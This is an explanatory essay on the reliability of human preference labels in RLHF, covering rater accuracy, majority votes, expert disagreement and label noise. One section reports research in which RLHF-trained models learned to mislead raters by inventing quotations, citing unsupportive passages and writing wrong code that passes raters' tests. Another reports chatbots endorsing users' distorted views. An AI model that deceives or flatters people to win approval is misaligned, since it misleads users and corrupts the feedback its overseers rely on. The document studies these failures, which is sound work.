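Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the passage answers. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had started with 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs and dismissed those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model, so the remaining raters were probably better than the average crowd worker.

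The passage raters had three minutes per question. They could see the full passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. The programming raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

| Setting | Increase in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | False approval rate, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
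| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' output after RLHF, but hardly more of it was correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses these results, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the passage model trained with the general reward. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

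The raters kept trying. They used the full three minutes on passages in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people and is consistent with a shared error.

The trained passage model was better at making up evidence than the untrained one. For a question about an article on open access publishing, it supported the wrong option with invented quotations containing precise sums of money. A rater agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported the answer. The untrained model also invented evidence, but raters sometimes noticed that the evidence was nonsense or irrelevant. In other cases the trained model quoted real lines from the passage that didn't support its conclusion. These are harder to catch because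 a rater who looks for the quotation will find it.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one example where both models' programs were wrong, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed as soon as the rater tried it. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the rater wrote. The trained model's code also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters who couldn't follow it had to rely on their tests.

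The models were small and are now old, and the raters had little time. The pay scheme also discouraged programming raters from answering "unsure". They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one and $2 for "unsure", so a rater who was guessing could expect $5 on average by claiming to be certain. Because "unsure" counted as not approving the program, the scheme may have raised the false approval rate both before and after training.

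### What the reward model didn't see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was as ordinary as the paper claims. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the passage task received the question, the two options and the answering model's argument, but never the passage. The reward models could therefore only score how convincing the argument sounded. Wen and colleagues list the same inputs, without the passage, when they describe the training data for the task-specific reward model.

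The answering model was missing most of the passage too, because the code cut the text off early. According to a check using GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model that can't find the right answer but is rewarded for sounding right can learn little except how to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward. When they used the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. Next they gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and changed the prompts, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a third run, they kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern doesn't depend only on the missing text, and it may not carry over to other models.

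They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the study with human raters. They found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems. It also capped program length, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read.

The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because people who judge answers often can't consult the whole text either. This is a weak defence of their claim to have used a standard pipeline, because the reward model had no access to the passage, while even a hurried rater can search it for a name or a date.

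The critique makes the paper poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, although Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for people's approval gives models an incentive to mislead them. It weakens the finding about raters much less, since they approved up to 70% of the wrong answers despite having the whole passage. A developer who collected verdicts on similar answers under similar conditions could expect similar labels, regardless of how the model had learned to write that way.

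### What five votes would do

Wen and colleagues report only individual verdicts, so the last two columns use the voting formula to calculate what would happen if five raters judged each wrong output and the majority decided. The calculation assumes that raters vote independently and that every wrong output is equally hard to spot.

| Setting | One rater, before RLHF | One rater, after RLHF | Five votes, before RLHF | Five votes, after RLHF |
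|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 43.8% | 84.0% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 76.6% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 15.8% | 46.1% |

As in Condorcet's theorem, adding voters makes the majority less likely to approve a wrong output when the false approval rate is below 50%, and more likely when it is above 50%. In both passage settings, the rate was below 50% before training and above 50% after, so a majority vote would have removed some errors before training but added errors afterwards. For programs, the rate ended just below 50%, so five raters would have been hardly better than one.

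Neither assumption is realistic. Raters who rely on the same cues don't vote independently. In the extreme case where all five always agree, five votes give the same false approval rate as one. For programs before RLHF, that would be 29.6% instead of 15.8%.

Differences in difficulty also matter, as they did in the mixture of easy and misleading items, so an average error rate below 50% doesn't guarantee that voting helps. Suppose half of the wrong programs fool 20% of raters and the other half fool 75.8%, for the observed average of 47.9%. A majority of five independent raters would then approve 5.8% of the easy half and 90.5% of the hard half. The overall rate would be 48.1%, slightly worse than with a single rater.

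The calculation also covers verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" on single outputs, whereas a preference vote compares two answers. A rater who would have approved a wrong answer on its own might choose the right one if she saw both, especially if a contradiction between them led her to look something up. If both answers are wrong, as the outputs from both versions of the model were here, the more convincing one will probably win.

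### Persuasion and good reasons

Raters have good reason to use these cues, since people who understand lift can often explain it clearly, and someone who has read the relevant court case can cite it. A clear, well-supported answer should win the vote, and a developer wouldn't want raters to mark it down for being convincing.

A cue such as a citation helps raters less as it becomes more common in wrong answers. Suppose raters compare pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and 60% of right answers cite a source but only 30% of wrong ones do. When just one answer in a pair has a citation, raters who choose it will be right 78% of the time. If models learn to put citations in 60% of their wrong answers, choosing the cited answer is no better than guessing. At 80%, that choice is right only 27% of the time. A vote among these raters then makes the labels worse, even though they judge answers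 the same way as before.

Evidence is more reliable when it is hard to fake. A wrong answer can easily sound as confident as a right one. It is much harder to produce a calculation that a rater can follow to a false result, or to find a quotation in the passage that actually supports the wrong option. But raters who lack the time or knowledge to follow the calculation or read the text around the quotation can't tell a good reason from a good imitation.

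Raters can also give too little weight to a real sign of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that their models' texts contained fewer factual errors when written in complex, technical language, but crowd workers' estimates of those errors barely changed.

Correct answers also need convincing explanations to win raters' approval. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the passage model only on whether it chose the correct option. It got more questions right, and false approvals rose much less than they had with the flawed rewards. But its explanations were generally unconvincing, which led raters to choose "unsure". A developer who kept only the outputs that raters approved would have discarded some correct ones.

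To find out how much tone affects its own labels, a developer could have an editor write a cautious and a confident version of each answer, without changing any claims, and ask raters whether each version is correct. If raters call the confident versions correct more often, the difference can't be due to the facts. This would be a cleaner test than the one by Hosking and colleagues, whose instructions changed the models' claims as well as their tone.

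## How lay majorities compare with experts

To measure how often a lay majority is wrong, researchers need better-informed people to judge the same items. Experiments that edit an answer's tone can show that raters respond to tone, but they don't measure this error rate. Researchers use the word "expert" loosely, to mean a professor, a doctoral student or anyone with a master's degree, so some comparisons between experts and lay raters reflect differences in diligence as much as in knowledge.

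### Factual quality

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions. The versions ran to about 100 or about 50 words, and some contained factual, spelling or grammatical mistakes. Minor factual errors included invented names. Major ones included advice to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. A crowd of 377 MTurk workers with good records judged 5,280 pairs of answers, and 20 people with master's degrees judged 200 of those pairs. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings for five of the versions, with 1000 as the starting value:

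| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd's Elo ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, while the experts' ratings imply 31%. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955, which implies that the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. The experts rated them 1040 and 787, which implies 81%.

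The crowd's errors seem to have been partly random and partly shared. Workers who click at random pull all the ratings towards 1000, which could explain the near-tie on accuracy. But random clicks are unlikely to put a wrong answer 55 points ahead of a correct one when each version took part in 880 comparisons. More likely, many workers preferred longer answers, which is a shared error if the label is meant to measure correctness. If five such workers voted independently on each pair, the short correct answer would win the majority vote about 35% of the time, compared with 42% for a single worker.

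Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Wu and Aji had removed questions that call for specialised expertise, and raters didn't need any to doubt Floga. The experts had no particular training in the subjects of the questions. They spent about two minutes on each pair, and their advantage probably came largely from reading carefully. They also rated a long answer with one minor error well above a short correct one, which may be fair as a judgement of overall quality but not of accuracy. Their ratings are rough, because 200 comparisons across 66 possible pairings average only about three per pairing.

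MultiPref allows a more direct test, because two expert and two lay raters judged each of its 10,461 pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), its experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field, which is closer to what a developer would want. However, the dataset's official label pools all four votes, so two lay raters who miss a mistake can cancel out two experts who spot it. The disagreement figures from Zhang and colleagues also pool the four votes. With the individual votes, a developer could sort the pairs by subject and check whether experts agree with one another more often than with lay raters. The raters also recorded a separate preference for truthfulness, which would suit this purpose better than their overall choice. However, with only two raters in each group, there is no majority within a group when its raters disagree.

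In medicine, the readers in Shekar and colleagues' study accepted most of the AI answers that physicians had doubted. That gap is more likely to involve a lack of medical knowledge, since even a careful reader without medical training may be unable to spot the problem.

### Applying a written rule

Lay raters might do better if they only had to apply somebody else's definition. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used texts from 14 published political science studies. Three doctoral students in political science labeled 100 texts from each study according to whether they fitted a category, such as negative campaigning. Each of 165 crowd workers then labeled 20 of the same texts from one study, using the same instructions.

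The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the students agreed with one another. Part of this gap may be because the students were also the researchers who had prepared the instructions, so they may have shared an understanding of the rules that they hadn't written down.

The workers disagreed more on texts that had also divided the students, so a divided lay vote on this kind of task is some evidence that the text is a borderline case. That is a reason to reread the rule before attributing the disagreement to rater error.

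### Emotional support

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner and must therefore despise her, a chatbot can comfort her (which the paper calls Soothe), suggest another explanation (Reframe), or agree that the friend despises her (Endorse). The paper measured each of these with three questions about specific behaviours.

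Two experts from a university counselling programme judged 60 responses written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So did members of the public, with about three people rating each response:

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between individual lay raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the lay average and the expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
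| When both experts saw the behaviour, how often the lay majority did too | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| When neither expert saw it, how often the lay majority agreed | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The lay–lay row covers all 90 responses that the public rated. The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, a detection rate of 60%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide (42% to 75%), but even at its upper end the lay majority would miss a quarter of the instances.

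Chi and colleagues describe this as a blind spot, but the last two rows average about 73% for all three behaviours, which suggests that lay raters weren't worse overall at judging endorsement but erred in the other direction. They saw comfort where the experts saw none, and missed endorsement that the experts saw. Missing endorsement matters more to a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from reinforcing users' worst interpretations.

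An overall preference vote would have helped even less. In a larger set of about 9,000 responses, a chatbot told to act as a close friend endorsed users' views more than one told to act as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two versions almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Chi and colleagues did not measure how such replies affected the people who received them, and they accept that endorsement is sometimes right, for example when someone has been treated unfairly.

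Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Fifty conversations came from each of four datasets, each with its own questions. The three experts, also among the paper's authors, were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar trained by one of them. In the next table, the expert column gives the median weighted kappa across the three pairs of experts. The last column compares the lay rating, averaged where there was more than one, with the experts' median rating.

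| Dataset and lay ratings per conversation | What raters judged | Experts with one another | Lay raters with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues (2) | Understanding of feelings | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| | Relevance | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| | Fluency | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| EPITOME (1, after training) | Warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| | Exploring the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| | Communicating understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 |
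| Perceived Empathy (2 to 4) | Whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen (six questions) | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| | Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| | Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| | Effort | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Lend an Ear (2 to 11) | Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| | Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| | Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 |
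| | Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| | Turning the conversation to oneself | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| | Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Lay raters did worst at noticing when someone dismissed another person's feelings. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of the four lay raters agreed. The others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged her to say more or showed understanding. Lay raters also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters judged what supporters seemed to intend instead of what they wrote.

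Averaging several lay ratings didn't close the gap, as one would expect if most lay raters are too generous in the same way. Kumar and colleagues seem too pessimistic about training. They conclude that it didn't close the gap either, noting that the EPITOME raters had received up to an hour of training with feedback. Those raters worked alone on each conversation, yet on two of the three questions they matched the experts' median at least as well as the experts matched one another. EPITOME has a simpler three-point scale and different conversations, so this isn't a clean test of training, but it is a reason to try training before collecting more votes.

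### Why the agreement figures can't be compared directly

Wu and Aji report a kappa of 0.08 between crowd and experts, and Chi and colleagues report 0.53 for Soothe. The two numbers measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that lay people judge comfort six or seven times as well as they judge facts.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement as follows:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

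Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura and colleagues use, applies a similar correction to any number of raters. Their three students agreed on 90% of labels for whether a text dealt with commercial issues and 72% for gun control, but alpha was lower for commercial issues, at 0.37 against 0.41. Few texts dealt with commercial issues, so raters who nearly always said "no" would agree about 84% of the time by chance. For gun control, chance agreement was about 52%.

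The rating scale also matters. In the quadratic weighted kappa that Chi, Kumar and their colleagues use, a one-point disagreement on a five-point scale counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-point disagreement. Wu and Aji's raters chose one of two answers or a tie, and their kappa counts all disagreements equally.

Averaging also raises the figures. In the study by Chi and colleagues, lay raters seem to agree with experts on Soothe (0.53) much better than with one another (0.27). But the first figure compares an average of about three lay raters with an average of two experts, and the second compares single raters. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability grows when k raters' scores are averaged:

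$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the reliability of one rater, r, is 0.27, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.53. For Endorse, where r is 0.08, the average of three has a reliability of only 0.21, and it would take about thirteen raters to reach 0.53. Reliability here means that another group of the same size would give similar scores, so thirteen raters who all overlook endorsement would still be very reliable.

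A developer who wants to know whether lay raters are good enough should measure how well lay raters agree with experts and how well experts agree with each other, using the same items, the same statistic and the same number of raters on each side.

### Translation and prose

In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading translation systems, with the full document in view. Crowd workers had already scored the same systems for an annual competition. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The crowd workers may have missed errors because a fluent sentence can misstate the original, and a reader who concentrates on fluency won't notice. Translation systems have changed a great deal since then, but the same risk arises wherever raters must compare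 a text with something they can't easily check.

In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared how expert and lay readers judged literary prose. The experts, who had trained in creative writing programmes, strongly preferred passages by human writers to passages from AI models given only instructions and examples. Lay readers had no such clear preference. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, both groups became more favourable to the AI text, and the experts came to prefer it.

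Judging a clichéd passage is partly a matter of taste, unlike judging a mistranslation, so a developer should treat the lay majority as mistaken only if the developer wanted to know what trained writers think.

### When experts disagree

Experts can also be unreliable, so their labels can benefit from voting as well. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, used expert raters paid $250 an hour. For general questions, three experts judged whether each answer was correct. All three agreed in only 61% of cases at first, and in 75% after they got better instructions. If their errors were independent and all answers equally hard, 75% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 91% of the time and a majority of three about 98%.

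The doctoral students in Nakamura and colleagues' study also disagreed mainly when the question was unclear. Their alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. A clearer rule for judging whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, one of the poorly defined tasks, raised alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. A developer who compared lay raters with a single student on the first version of that task could have blamed the raters for disagreement caused by the unclear question.

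A clearer question won't settle every disagreement. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine researchers and technology professionals who had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are only weak evidence that experts disagree with themselves. The experts also had trouble explaining how they judged. When Lin and colleagues had a language model try to imitate each expert, adding the expert's written criteria to a description of their background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine.

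In medicine, *CQA-Eval* (2025) reports that a model judge can agree with experts on the correctness and relevance of clinical answers at least as well as the experts agree with one another. The model was compared with the experts' average, which gave it an advantage, but the result still suggests that one clinician's verdict is a weak reference label.

Expert agreement may also be inflated. Two of the three experts in Kumar and colleagues' study were a teacher and their student, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same approach.

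When experts disagree about a fact, adding lay votes won't settle it. The developer can give the experts a clearer question, let them discuss their reasons, or mark the item as unsettled.

### When lay votes are good enough

Combining lay ratings works well on tasks that need little specialist knowledge. In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues compared MTurk workers with expert labels on five language tasks, including rating how strongly headlines expressed emotions such as anger or joy. Averaging about four workers' emotion ratings was enough, on average, to match a single expert. Fluent readers already know most of what they need to recognise an angry headline, and the workers' errors evidently differed enough to cancel out. A developer can't assume that lay raters judging a long answer about medicine will have the knowledge they need or make errors that cancel out.

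Lay raters may be better than experts at judging how ordinary people will react. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, people who had described their problems answered six questions about how understood, validated or cared for they felt. Lay raters agreed with these answers better than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The experts agreed well with one another, but people are the natural authority on how they themselves feel.

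Kumar and colleagues' less flattering explanation is that both groups may have given high scores out of politeness. Weighted kappa penalises raters who use lower numbers, even if they put the responses in the same order, so the experts may have scored worse because they were strict. Comparing rankings would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, the low figures show that neither the experts nor the lay raters predicted the recipients' reports well.

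A developer might want both kinds of label for the same reply. If the man who cancelled dinner had a sick child, a reply that agrees he is hateful may please the user but mislead her. Her rating is good evidence that the reply pleased her, but the counsellors' rating is better evidence of whether it misled her.

### What to expect by type of task

The evidence is thinnest for specialist questions and literary prose. The last column assumes that raters vote separately and that the developer adds more people of the same kind.

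| Task | What lay raters can see | What they tend to miss | Do more votes help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday factual questions | That a full, correct answer is better than an equally full one with major errors | Errors in a long answer when the alternative is short | With careless clicks, yes; with a shared liking for length, no |
| Specialist questions, such as medicine | Whether the answer is easy to follow | Errors that take training to recognise | Only if most raters would get the item right |
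| Sorting texts by a written rule | Clear cases | Borderline cases and unstated parts of the rule | On clear cases; elsewhere a better rule helps more |
| Emotional support | Relevance and warmth | Subtle dismissal, and agreement with a doubtful interpretation | They make scores steadier but not less generous |
| Translation | Natural wording | Departures from the original text | Not if raters all judge mainly by fluency |
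| Literary prose | What they enjoy reading | Some faults of craft that trained writers notice | For measuring readers' taste, yes; for predicting experts' views, probably not |
| Emotion in headlines and similar language tasks | Most of what an expert sees | Occasional cases, differing from rater to rater | Yes; about four matched one expert on emotion |
| What users like | Their own reactions | Effects they don't notice or that appear later | Yes, if the raters resemble the users |

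## What label errors do to the trained model

Training fits a reward model to the pattern that best explains all its labels, and the model then applies that pattern to answers nobody has rated. Wrong labels therefore do more lasting damage when they follow a pattern. Random mistakes mostly make the model's predictions less confident, but if raters keep making the same mistake, the model learns to make it too.

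### Random flips

Suppose a fraction P of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B, and misclicks and other accidents flip each recorded choice with probability e. The share of labels favouring A is then

$$(1-e)P + e(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Accidental flips at a rate e below one half shrink the leading answer's margin by a factor of 1 − 2e but don't reverse it. If 80% of raters would choose A and accidents flip 20% of the labels, A gets 68% of the labels. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p), fall from 1.39 to 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry formula the log-odds equal the gap between the two scores, so the reward model learns a smaller gap in the right direction. The developer's main problem is needing more data, because with 20% flips it takes nearly three times as many labels to detect which of two close answers is ahead.

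This reasoning holds only if e is the same for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models the chance of a flip as depending on features of the pair. If e rises above one half for some kind of pair, the formula reverses the preference for those pairs. The wing question is an example, because most raters chose an answer they would have rejected if they had known the physics.

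### When raters reward the wrong feature

Suppose raters respond to two features of an answer. Being correct adds 1.0 to its log-odds of being chosen, and sounding confident adds 1.5. A wrong confident answer then has log-odds of 0.5 against a correct hedged one, so it wins 62% of single votes. If five such raters vote independently, it wins the majority vote 72% of the time.

| Pair | Single votes | Log-odds | Majorities of five | Log-odds |
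|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beats wrong, same tone | 73% | 1.0 | 88% | 1.95 |
| Confident beats hedged, both correct or both wrong | 82% | 1.5 | 95% | 3.05 |
| Wrong and confident beats correct and hedged | 62% | 0.5 | 72% | 0.95 |

A reward model fitted to the majority labels has to reproduce the last column, so when the two features conflict, it prefers the wrong answer by almost twice the margin of a model fitted to single votes. Voting also nearly doubles the reward for being correct, so the relative importance of the two features hardly changes.

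A shared error does this kind of damage only if the feature behind it is present in the reward model's input. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favoured what they read last. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, without information about its position on the rater's screen, so a bias towards the second response acts like random error if the developer shuffles the order. Shuffling doesn't reduce biases related to length, tone or citations, because those features are in the text the model scores.

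### Experiments with added errors

Researchers measure the effect of wrong labels by corrupting a known share of a dataset's labels and training a model on the result. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to supply the "correct" labels for summaries and chatbot replies. They then added errors and trained a smaller language model with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model with 45% of labels wrong, but lost to it at 50%.

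Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise and concluded that the amount of noise affects the trained model but the kind does not. None of the three was tied to a visible feature such as length, so the conclusion covers only errors unrelated to such features.

Reward models are also fairly tolerant of random errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipping labels had little effect on accuracy at first, while the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%, as the formula implies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is supposed to be better. Average accuracy was 84.3% without added noise, 80.4% with 25% random labels and 75.7% with 50%. Some random labels are right by chance, so the shares of wrong labels were lower than those percentages.

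*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) argues that accuracy understates the damage. Wu trained a small and a larger reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data after flipping up to half of the labels. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved once 16% of labels were flipped for the small model, or 33% for the larger one. Some of this is the harmless shrinkage that the formula predicts. More worryingly, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Random errors can therefore produce a systematic bias, because the reward model relied on length when the labels no longer carried information.

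It also matters which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, he nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters presumably mislabel close pairs more often, so their errors may do more harm than the same number spread evenly across all pairs. But Wu flipped all the close pairs, whereas a rater who guesses gets about half of them right.

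*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between random and patterned errors. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, with labels flipped either at random or so that the shorter answer was marked as better. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the trained model preferred the answer labeled as better. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels.

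| Method | Kind of flip | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO | By length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

With DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO did better at 10% but worse than chance from 20% onwards. Cho and colleagues' own method declined more steadily, but still fell to 52.0% when they flipped 40% by length. These results come from one small model and an artificial bias, and the uneven DPO figures suggest that a difference of a point or two means little.

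Accuracy fell in this experiment because the test labels didn't contain the new bias. If the same biased raters had labeled both the training and test sets, the damage would not have been visible in the accuracy score.

### How many labels are wrong?

Several papers estimate how much of a preference dataset is wrong. Gao and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 40%, but most of the figures behind it describe labels from AI systems. Their only figure for people, 19% to 37%, comes from a 2023 study of MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. For Anthropic's data and for TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that OpenAI's raters compared, the estimates use different standards of comparison:

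| Dataset | Labels compared with | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own researchers, on about 320 pairs | About 37% |
| Anthropic | 50 online participants | About 44% |
| Anthropic | A panel of eight reward models | About 26% with little or no agreement |
| Anthropic | A reward model trained on the same labels | 25% |
| TL;DR | A reward model trained on the same labels | 20% |

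The second row comes from Wu, who also tested how firmly his participants held their preferences. He sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. In 91% of these cases, they didn't object. Some may have noticed the switch and said nothing, but the result suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers aren't strongly held.

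The panel result comes from *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024). For 7% of the labels, all eight reward models gave the higher score to the answer that the worker had rejected. For another 19%, one to three of the models agreed with the worker. In one case where all eight disagreed with the worker, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the worker chose a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

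The panel was right about the dog, but it is not ground truth, because its eight reward models also learned from preference data. Yeh and colleagues picked them for their high scores on RewardBench, which also consists of preference judgments. If the models' training data favoured long, confident answers, all eight may do so too, and their agreement would then be misleading. The panel also had no option to mark both answers as bad. This probably inflated its disagreement with the labels in the harmlessness data, where 39% of labels had little or no support from the panel, compared with 21% in the helpfulness data.

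To check the panel of reward models, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs. These people agreed with an original label more often when more of the reward models had agreed with it. Where the whole panel and a majority of the three people rejected the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases to plain mislabeling. The panel therefore finds many real mistakes. But the relabeling was itself a small majority vote, by people using their own sense of what was helpful or harmless, so the check would miss errors that the panel and ordinary readers both make.

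The last two rows of the table have a more obvious weakness. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the original labels and then counted the labels it contradicted. If most raters share an error, the reward model learns it and counts their labels as correct. It may also count a dissenting rater's correct label as a mistake. Such estimates can be too high because they include close calls where either choice is reasonable, or too low because they leave out shared errors.

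Wang and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper, report that a large Llama 3 model trained on Anthropic's data, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer dataset got no more than 60% right on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, where guessing would get 50%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 got more than 80%. They treat this as evidence of poor data quality in the older sets. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so wrong labels may not explain the whole gap. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* notes, for example, that Anthropic's data contain many pairs of similar responses, and a reward model learns less from these even when the label is right.

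Training only on pairs that raters agree about ought to help if random errors were the main problem. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tried this with a crowd who judged simulated bodies learning to stand, walk and run, and it did not meaningfully improve the result. There may have been few mistakes to remove, since it is easy to see whether a figure is walking, and filtering also discards usable data. Huang and colleagues usually got better chatbots by giving agreed pairs more weight, but they also re-estimated the labels, so agreement alone may not explain the gain. Neither method would remove errors that raters share.

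### What majority labels do guarantee

One argument for majority labels comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. Suppose raters compare three answers to the same prompt. A gets 51% of the votes against B and 51% against C, while B gets 90% against C. Since A beats each of the others, it is the Condorcet winner, and many theorists think a good voting rule should put it first.

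A reward model trained on all the individual votes may not do so. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their total votes. B gets the highest score because its shares add up to 139 points (49 plus 90), compared with 102 for A and 59 for C. If the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with a majority label, A moves to the top because it wins two pairs, while B wins one and C none. The Copeland rule ranks options this way, by the number of rivals they beat.

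Xiao and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to majority labels always gives the Condorcet winner the highest score, if there is one. They note that labels based on a single vote per pair are also all-or-nothing, and offer this as one reason why RLHF works well in practice. But a single vote records only one rater's preference, which may differ from the majority's.

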